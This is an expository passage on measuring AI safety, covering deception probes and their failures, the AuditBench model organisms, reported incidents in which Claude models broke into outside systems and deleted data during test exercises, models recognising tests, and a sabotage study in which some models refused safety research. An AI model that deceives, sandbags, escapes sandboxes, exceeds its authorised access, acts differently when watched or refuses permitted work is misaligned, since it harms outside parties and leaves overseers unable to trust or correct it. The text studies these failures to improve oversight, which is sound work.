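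Testing a model on new items written in the same way as the old ones shows how much a leak matters, even if nobody knows how it happened. If a model fails 1 percent of the public items and would fail 5 percent of new ones, a test with about 280 items in each set would detect the difference four times out of five. The new items must be as difficult as the old ones, which is hard to arrange, as the replications of ImageNet showed. Models trained before the benchmark came out can serve as a control. If they do equally well on both sets and newer models do worse on the new one, a difference in difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The developer's records of training data and test runs are then the best way to tell leakage from overfitting.

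## Studies of detectors for hidden misbehaviour

People can usually tell from a reply alone whether a model helped with a crime. Deception is harder to label because a false reply may be a mistake, a line in a story or an attempt to mislead, and the transcript can look the same in each case. Researchers have still built many deception detectors, but their scores vary greatly between sets of transcripts.

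### How a linear probe works

The most common kind of deception detector is a linear probe. Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand activations for every token. A linear probe takes the list h from one chosen layer, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Logistic regression on labelled examples gives the weights w and the constant b. Researchers usually average the score over a reply's tokens and compare the average with a threshold. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an attention-based probe for high-stakes conversations that performed comparably to language-model monitors while using up to a million times less compute.

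Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how to train it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers take a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and insert it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Because the two replies are identical, the probe can tell them apart only by the instruction's effect on the model's activations. Researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply learn whether the finished statement is true. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) followed this approach with 306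 pairs.

All 306 facts come with the same two instructions, so the effective sample size for learning what dishonesty looks like in general is closer to one than to 306. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' AUROC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5 percent.

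### Scores on other data

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in situations unlike the training facts. In one, the model plays a trading bot that has traded on an insider tip and must answer its boss's questions. In another, the model sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Natarajan and colleagues report that AUROC exceeded 0.96 on such tests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated the experiment on role-play scenarios and matched the original result, with an AUROC of 0.963 and a sensitivity of 86.7 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

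The 1 percent false positive rate was measured on 1,000 ordinary chat requests, not on honest answers in the role-play scenarios. In the same study, the probe for a smaller model, Qwen3 VL 8B, had a sensitivity of 90.1 percent at that rate but an AUROC of only 0.817. If both figures came from the same harmless cases, the AUROC would have to be at least 0.89. The figures are consistent only if the AUROC comes from harder harmless cases, presumably the honest role-play answers, and at least 9 percent of those also exceed the threshold. The probe therefore seems to respond partly to role-play itself.

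Other researchers have found the same weakness. Parrack and colleagues (2025) confirmed that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, according to Natarajan and colleagues. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a large collection with six kinds of scenario. They found that the Goldowsky-Dill probes can fail to generalise, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.

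Natarajan and colleagues trained the probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested it on ten datasets from both earlier projects. These are five of the ten:

| Dataset | Transcripts | AUROC, default probe | AUROC, best of 16 targeted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (persuade a user of something false) | 560 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 125 | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 204 | 0.565 | 0.727 |
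| Sandbagging | 201 | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 204 | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Across all ten datasets, the default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. On the known facts it did worse than chance, scoring honest answers as more deceptive than lies. With about 200 transcripts the margin of error is about 0.08, so sampling error is unlikely to explain this result. The smallest dataset has only 54 transcripts, so an AUROC of 0.7 there would have a margin of about 0.14. Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, which may explain part of the gap between 0.518 and the earlier result on sandbagging.

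The last column is too optimistic as a forecast because it gives the score of whichever of the 16 targeted probes did best on each dataset. Each probe uses instructions about one type of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration. When the researchers chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested all 16 on the other half, their choice came first 45 percent of the time. A single probe chosen for all ten datasets averaged only 0.721.

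Detectors that transfer poorly can also raise false alarms. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that detectors trained on MASK and set to catch 90 percent of lies flagged more than 30 percent of truthful answers in a new dataset on Qwen models.

### What the probes had learned

Von Klinski and colleagues tested what probes respond to by having three models answer factual questions, both as ordinary assistants and in the role of 15 characters who reject the facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 answers in total. In the simple version of the test, each answer follows the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) that produced it, so a probe can do well just by recognising the character's prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026)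 describes this as an inherent limitation of datasets whose honest and deceptive cases differ only by system prompt.

The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. They also built tests of specific wrong cues. In one, the model must put its answer in square brackets, but only the false answer is in brackets, so the true answer breaks the instruction. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

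| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Disobedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 truthful and dishonest answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
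| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.170 means the probe rated the wrong answer as more honest in 83 percent of pairs. The training data probably explains this. If the inserted replies are true facts, a model that gives one after an instruction to be dishonest is disobeying, so the "dishonest" examples are also the disobedient ones. A probe can then separate the examples by either honesty or obedience. The probe with the most training data did worst on this test, so collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove a wrong cue.

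Natarajan and colleagues observed something similar when their model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions encouraged it to downplay safety problems. When asked whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would also explain a score below chance on the known facts, where many scenarios involve such roles.

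The new probe's perfect score on the disobedience test is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove disobedience as a cue. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, but the researchers expect that other wrong cues remain to be found. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of their cue tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

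### Whether the labels mean deception

A detector's score also depends on the labels being right. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate these detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They give three reasons why a transcript labelled "deceptive" may not contain strategic deception.

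Behaviour that looks like deliberate deception may be a trained reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but it would take further experiments to tell.

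The model may also be playing a role. In one MASK scenario, it is a secret service agent who has hidden a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also wrote stage directions about its straight posture and calm face. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the scenario was real. When they asked the model who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test, where the model also plays a character from an elaborate prompt.

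Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and conclude that the prompt probably changed its belief about itself. If so, the answer "I am Qwen" was honest, though a researcher might label it a lie because it contradicts Gemini's answers elsewhere. Their evidence is that Gemini was very hard to talk out of this identity, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked after MASK prompts.

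Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose that of 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, 80 are role-play and 20 are strategic deception. A detector that flags only the 20 strategic cases will have a measured sensitivity of 20 percent, while one that flags only the 80 role-play cases will score 80 percent despite missing all the strategic deception. Increasing the sample to ten thousand transcripts with the same mixture would not change these scores.

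### Five ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find none sufficient alone. One is to detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Known falsehoods are much easier to produce, and for plain facts it is fairly easy to check what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, asked the ordinary assistant each question five times to confirm its default answer. They counted any contradiction of that answer as a lie, even in role-play, because the user sees the same false statement either way. This is a reasonable target for a product that should not spread falsehoods, but it covers less of what worries Smith and colleagues. A model can also mislead by leaving things out, and its beliefs about its own aims are much harder to check than its beliefs about plain facts.

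Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the reasoning contains a plan to deceive, the label is almost certainly correct. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But every confirmed case then includes a written plan, so a detector could succeed by spotting its wording, and any deception without a written plan would be labelled harmless. A high score would therefore support claims only about models that write out their plans.

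A third option is the model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Smith and colleagues were at first optimistic that researchers could label such a model from what they had trained into it. However, training shapes what a model does more reliably than what it believes, and a model organism's beliefs are as hard to check as any other model's. Model organisms are more useful for the simpler task of testing whether a detector finds the behaviour that researchers trained into them.

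Researchers can avoid artificial prompts by studying deception that arises naturally, for instance in agents that cheat on programming tasks. An agent's actions are also better evidence of what it believes than its words alone. But natural cases have more possible explanations than prompted ones, and today's models may not deceive strategically in ordinary use at all.

The remaining workaround is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they generalise. The probe results offer some support for this. The original probe was trained on one-sentence facts and did well on insider trading. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues was trained on city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, and its AUROC was at least 0.900 on the characters in all three models. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether detectors will generalise, though they don't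 predict failure. Such a test would require confirmed cases of strategic deception, and a developer would need evidence from it before stopping a release on a probe's alarm. The new probe's results don't answer this objection, since they concern false statements in role-play, but they show that training on one kind of simple case can prepare a detector for another if the training data rule out the obvious wrong cues.

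### Counting models instead of transcripts

Suppose a developer tests a detector on five model organisms, with 1,000 transcripts from each, and it works on all five. Treating the 5,000 transcripts as independent successes would give a 95 percent lower bound of 99.9 percent on its success rate, but that bound applies to new transcripts from the same five models. For a claim that the detector will work on a new model with a hidden flaw, the sample size is five models, and the exact 95 percent lower bound is 55 percent (0.05^(1/5)).

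| Organisms tested, all successes | Lower bound on the success rate for new organisms |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Transcripts from one organism are correlated, like repeated runs of one scenario, because they share the same flaw. Even with a correlation of 0.5, five organisms give an effective sample size of at most ten, however many transcripts each produces. Transcripts are a suitable unit when a developer wants to monitor one known model for one known behaviour, provided the transcripts come from enough different scenarios.

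These bounds also assume that future flawed models will resemble the model organisms. Researchers choose which flaws to train and how to train them, so the organisms are not a random sample of flawed models.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of model organisms described here. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B but only 14 distinct hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. They also released versions of a smaller Qwen model, but the main results use only Llama.

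An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another model judges any guess to be right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so the success rate for each set is based on 896 runs.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
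| Making the model write the user's messages, with many generated contexts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of replies, with many generated openings | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the open-source audit tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change a model's activations performed worse than the best tools that only prompt it. The five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Pushing activations towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

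How the model was trained affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 percent of runs when the model had learned its behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded on only 22.2 percent when the model had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. In this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well it works on the harder ones.

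If the 896 runs were independent, the 35.5 percent success rate for ordinary chat would have an interval of 32 to 39 percent. But success depends heavily on the behaviour. The agent found the behaviour about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the one about deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. If each behaviour counts as one observation, the result is about 5 successes in 14, with an exact interval of 13 to 65 percent. Comparisons between tools are more precise because all the tools were tested on the same models.

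All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure the false positive rate on models that have none. The agent would also produce ten guesses about a harmless model, and a developer would have to decide which, if any, to believe.

### Traces of training

A detector can also succeed on a model organism by picking up signs of how researchers made it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) for the finding that narrow fine-tuning (further training on one subject) changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. They warn that this may make their organisms easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

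Suppose researchers train 20 copies of a model to have hidden aims and another 20 on harmless subjects. To tell the two groups apart, a detector has to find something specific to the hidden aims. If the second group had no extra training, a detector that only recognised fine-tuning would get a perfect score, but it would be useless on commercial models because companies fine-tune nearly all of them.

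Some of AuditBench's best results may depend on traces of the models' training data. In one hidden behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training data were full of them. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Raw text completion likewise did best on models trained on documents, with a success rate of 86.6 percent in the easiest group. These are legitimate ways to audit models with such training data, but a model that developed a hidden aim in another way might have no comparable traces.

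A similar problem arises when transcripts share a template. If every deceptive case contains a boss, a secret and a direct question, and the harmless cases are requests for recipes, a detector can tell them apart by subject matter without detecting deception. Image classifiers in radiology have also relied on incidental features in this way.

### Holding out scenarios, behaviours and models

The usual random split into training and test transcripts doesn't expose these shortcuts, because the same templates and models appear in both sets. Researchers can instead hold out whole groups of transcripts, such as all those from one template or model, and the choice of group determines which claims a good score supports.

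| Held out from training | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random transcripts | The detector works on more transcripts from the same scenarios and models |
| Whole scenarios, with all their variants | It works in new situations with the same kind of misbehaviour |
| Whole behaviours | It works on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training |
| Whole models, including every version from the same base model | It works on other models |

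When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80 percent of each dataset and tested them on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The default probe, which was not trained on any of the ten, averaged 0.689. Some of that gap is legitimate, since training on sandbagging should help a probe detect sandbagging. But a developer who reported only the random-split results would not know how the probe performs on other kinds of data.

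Several newer studies use stricter splits. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains on role-play and tests on insider trading and sandbagging. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) holds out a dataset in one test and both a dataset and a model in another. Holding out both is closest to what a developer faces when a new model comes out and people use it in unexpected ways.

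The held-out groups must also not be used to choose the layer, the threshold or the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their auditing tools on 12 of the 56 models, and those 12 covered six behaviours. Another 12 models have the same six behaviours but the stronger training against confession, so only the remaining 32 models, which cover eight other behaviours, tested the tools on both new models and new behaviours. The overall success rates combine results from all 56 models.

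One of the paper's two case studies uses one of the 12 development models, which has a hidden hostility to AI regulation. The agent identified this hostility in 1 of 16 runs through ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret. The result shows that the tool can help, but because the researchers set its filter using the development models, an estimate of how often it helps should come from the other eight behaviours. Even if a tool found all eight, the lower bound on its success rate for new behaviours would be 69 percent.

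## Observations of AI systems after release

Real use is the most direct check on a safety claim because users send a model inputs that no test included, but most records of real use are private. The failures that a company has documented most thoroughly fall between testing and real use. They occurred when pre-release security tests accidentally reached the real internet.

### Four attacks on real systems

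In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open.

| Model | Runs | What led it off course | What it did |
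|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It planned to reach the target through PyPI, the public repository for Python software | Uploaded a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | 1 | The target machine shut down during the exercise | Broke into an unrelated system, but stopped after recognising a real company |
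| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It disabled its own target, and the command for quitting didn't work | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's data |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. That search missed a group of transcripts, and the fourth incident came to light in August, when staff were gathering files for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, but this method can't find misbehaviour that leaves no signs of internet access.

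### Why the earlier tests gave no warning

Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It blames two tendencies: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and recklessness, in which it pursues a task despite possible harm. During the incident, Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Its reasoning clearly treated the systems as real for about 1 percent of its actions. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems.

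Earlier tests had found only milder forms of both tendencies, so they had not shown how severe the problem could get. Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so the incidents were a case of dataset shift.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment evaluations. This was the only early sign of a problem, and the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a model trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with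 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

The missing practice is one of several possible causes. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it suspects that flawed training tasks taught models to reward hack. It also suggests that models unsure whether they are in a simulation may assume they are, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. But biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which is some evidence that training didn't directly reward it.

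Anthropic tested some explanations by replaying parts of the transcripts with small changes. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unmodified replays. Adding a record that showed the company to be a long-established business barely changed the rate (67 percent), but a banner forbidding access reduced it to 23 percent, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real and had assumed it had permission to act. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

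These experiments are better evidence about causes than the models' own explanations. But they rely on one transcript per model, so they are weak evidence about other situations.

### What an incident count leaves out

Calculating a failure rate from seven runs requires a suitable denominator. Six of the runs were among the 141,000 transcripts in the first search, or about one in 23,500. Dividing all seven by the 481 million transcripts in the later search gives about one in 69 million. Neither figure estimates how often a model attacks outsiders when it can reach the internet and has no permitted way to finish its task. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions for this behaviour arise in deployment.

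Incident reports are also selective. These cases are public because Anthropic searched for them and decided to publish them. A company that searched less would have fewer incidents to report and could look safer. METR has begun an independent investigation with access to transcripts from outside the incident periods, which should help with this problem at one company.

The interpretation of an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, partly because it took the models' statements about being in a simulation at face value. It later withdrew that interpretation. The open connection, the missing limits in the prompts, the impossible tasks and the models' reasoning all contributed, and counting incidents doesn't show how much each one did.

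One incident can nevertheless disprove a claim that a model never does something. It can also show testers which conditions they overlooked.

### Tests built from known failures

Anthropic has added three scenarios based on recent incidents to its standard pre-release tests. They run in simulated environments and gave these results:

| Scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
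| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution: at least one severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Task that requires leaving a sandbox: attempted escape | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified version of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Anthropic's text calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt an escape, but its chart gives the older Sonnet 4.6 a higher rate, 70 percent.)

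The zeros in the last row are somewhat informative because the test can detect the behaviour. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. The hacking results are harder to interpret because, in every run with severe harm, the model's output had correctly described the environment or the people in it as fake.

A test like this is useful for checking whether a known failure recurs. Suppose that 50 different situations can make a model reckless and that incidents have revealed four of them. A new model that passes tests based on those four may still fail in the other 46. If developers also train the model on similar scenarios, it may learn to stop in those four situations without becoming more careful in general, in which case its test score would improve much more than its safety.

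This problem only partly affects the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them, but both did better than Mythos 5 on 12 new scenarios designed to provoke it. But those scenarios had already provoked biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models, which gives newer models an advantage in the comparison. Later models will be harder to judge if the scenarios influence their training.

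*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI data to compare two ways of predicting how models behave in real use. One was Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave. The other was deployment simulation, which takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes everything after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, while Challenging Prompts did so 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. The percentages fit 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so the comparison is small.

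### Forecasts checked against real use

Deployment simulation samples ordinary conversations, so it provides the denominator that incident reports lack. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They made similar forecasts retrospectively for two earlier models. Most of the 60 forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

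The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 without those differences.

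Overall, the simulation worked about as well as a much simpler forecast that assumed every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler forecast did well because many rates barely changed. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, which matter most in deciding whether to release a new model.

Large samples of conversations can still miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. The ChatGPT conversations in the study also had little in common with a security exercise that runs for ten hours or more, so they would probably not have revealed the behaviour in Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts based on employees' coding sessions, which are closer to such an exercise. Checking forecasts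 after each release serves a similar purpose to the recurring local validation of medical prediction models.

### A release that tests stopped

Companies sometimes act on warnings from pre-release tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

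Anthropic had accepted a small decline in alignment scores to make Mythos 5 more usable. OpenAI faced a similar trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up a planned launch. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, but worse at staying within users' limits.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. Reused sets are most reliable for this kind of comparison between two models. But without the evaluations' names or the number of items, outsiders can't judge how large or certain the decline was. They also can't check the decision to scrap the launch against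 real use, because the public never used the model.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal evaluations, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series. In response to this uncertainty, OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

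### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can produce dataset shift even if the test items are otherwise just like real use, because the model itself behaves differently when it recognises a test. Let t be its failure rate when it takes a case for a test, and u its failure rate when it takes a case for real use. If it recognises a share a of test items as tests and mistakes a share b of real cases for tests, the gap between the test rate p and the rate in use q is

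p − q = (a − b) × (t − u)

The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from use, or if telling them apart makes no difference to its behaviour.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests by showing separate copies of the model complete records of tests and real conversations. The copies classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. If a model with these classification rates failed in 1 percent of the conversations it classified as tests and 5 percent of the others, its failure rate would be about 1 percent in testing and 4.8 percent in use.

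This example assumes that a model acts on what it could recognise if asked, which it may not do. Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. But Mythos 5 justified its attack by claiming that the internet was simulated, so a similar model might behave worse in a test than in use. It would also be dangerous whenever it mistook reality for a test.

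Developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model did this at similar rates in safety tests and real traffic, except on a jailbreak evaluation, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats such mentions as a lower bound on awareness, since models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time. Probes can detect a distinction that a model doesn't mention, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that they could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

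OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, but this is less reassuring if the newer model recognises more of them as tests.

### A search for sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. AISI tried to make the tests harder for the models to recognise. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had to help change or monitor a model, sometimes itself. The tasks included writing training data and choosing monitors, and gave the assistant chances to do poor work on purpose.

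The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. Like any clean score, this result gives only an upper bound on the rate of sabotage, and only for these kinds of scenario. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it would not be caught, or in response to a trigger they did not test.

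In the study's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help AISI's staff with their actual work. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the refusals were not purely a product of the tests.

The researchers asked models to distinguish tests from records of AISI's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When the test environment contained ordinary coding tasks, the best model picked out the test 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios. Without being asked, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers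 couldn't see its reasoning.

Better simulation of the tools and users can't fully solve this, because the sabotage tasks themselves arouse suspicion. Souly and colleagues note that the same tasks might arouse the same suspicion in real use. In the formula, b would then be close to a, and the test would still predict behaviour on those tasks. Checking this would require records of models doing sensitive safety research inside AI companies, but AISI's comparison data came from its own, more ordinary coding work.

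## Medical prediction models and the validation rules they led to

Medical researchers build a very large number of prediction models, but hospitals use few of them. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of COVID-19. Many models performed well in development but badly on other patients. Medical researchers developed rules for testing models in response to such failures, and most of these rules also apply to AI safety tests, with some changes.

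### A sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, their counts give this table:

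| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Chance can't explain the gap between the 0.63 measured at Michigan and Epic's figures, because the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.62 to 0.64.

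Part of the gap may come from differences in the labels. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. He did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he said its definition, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and of little use to doctors.

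The model may also have relied on doctors' suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which the early model had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Predictions made after doctors had begun to plan treatment have little value as warnings, and without them the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues caution that removing those predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the drop does not measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions.

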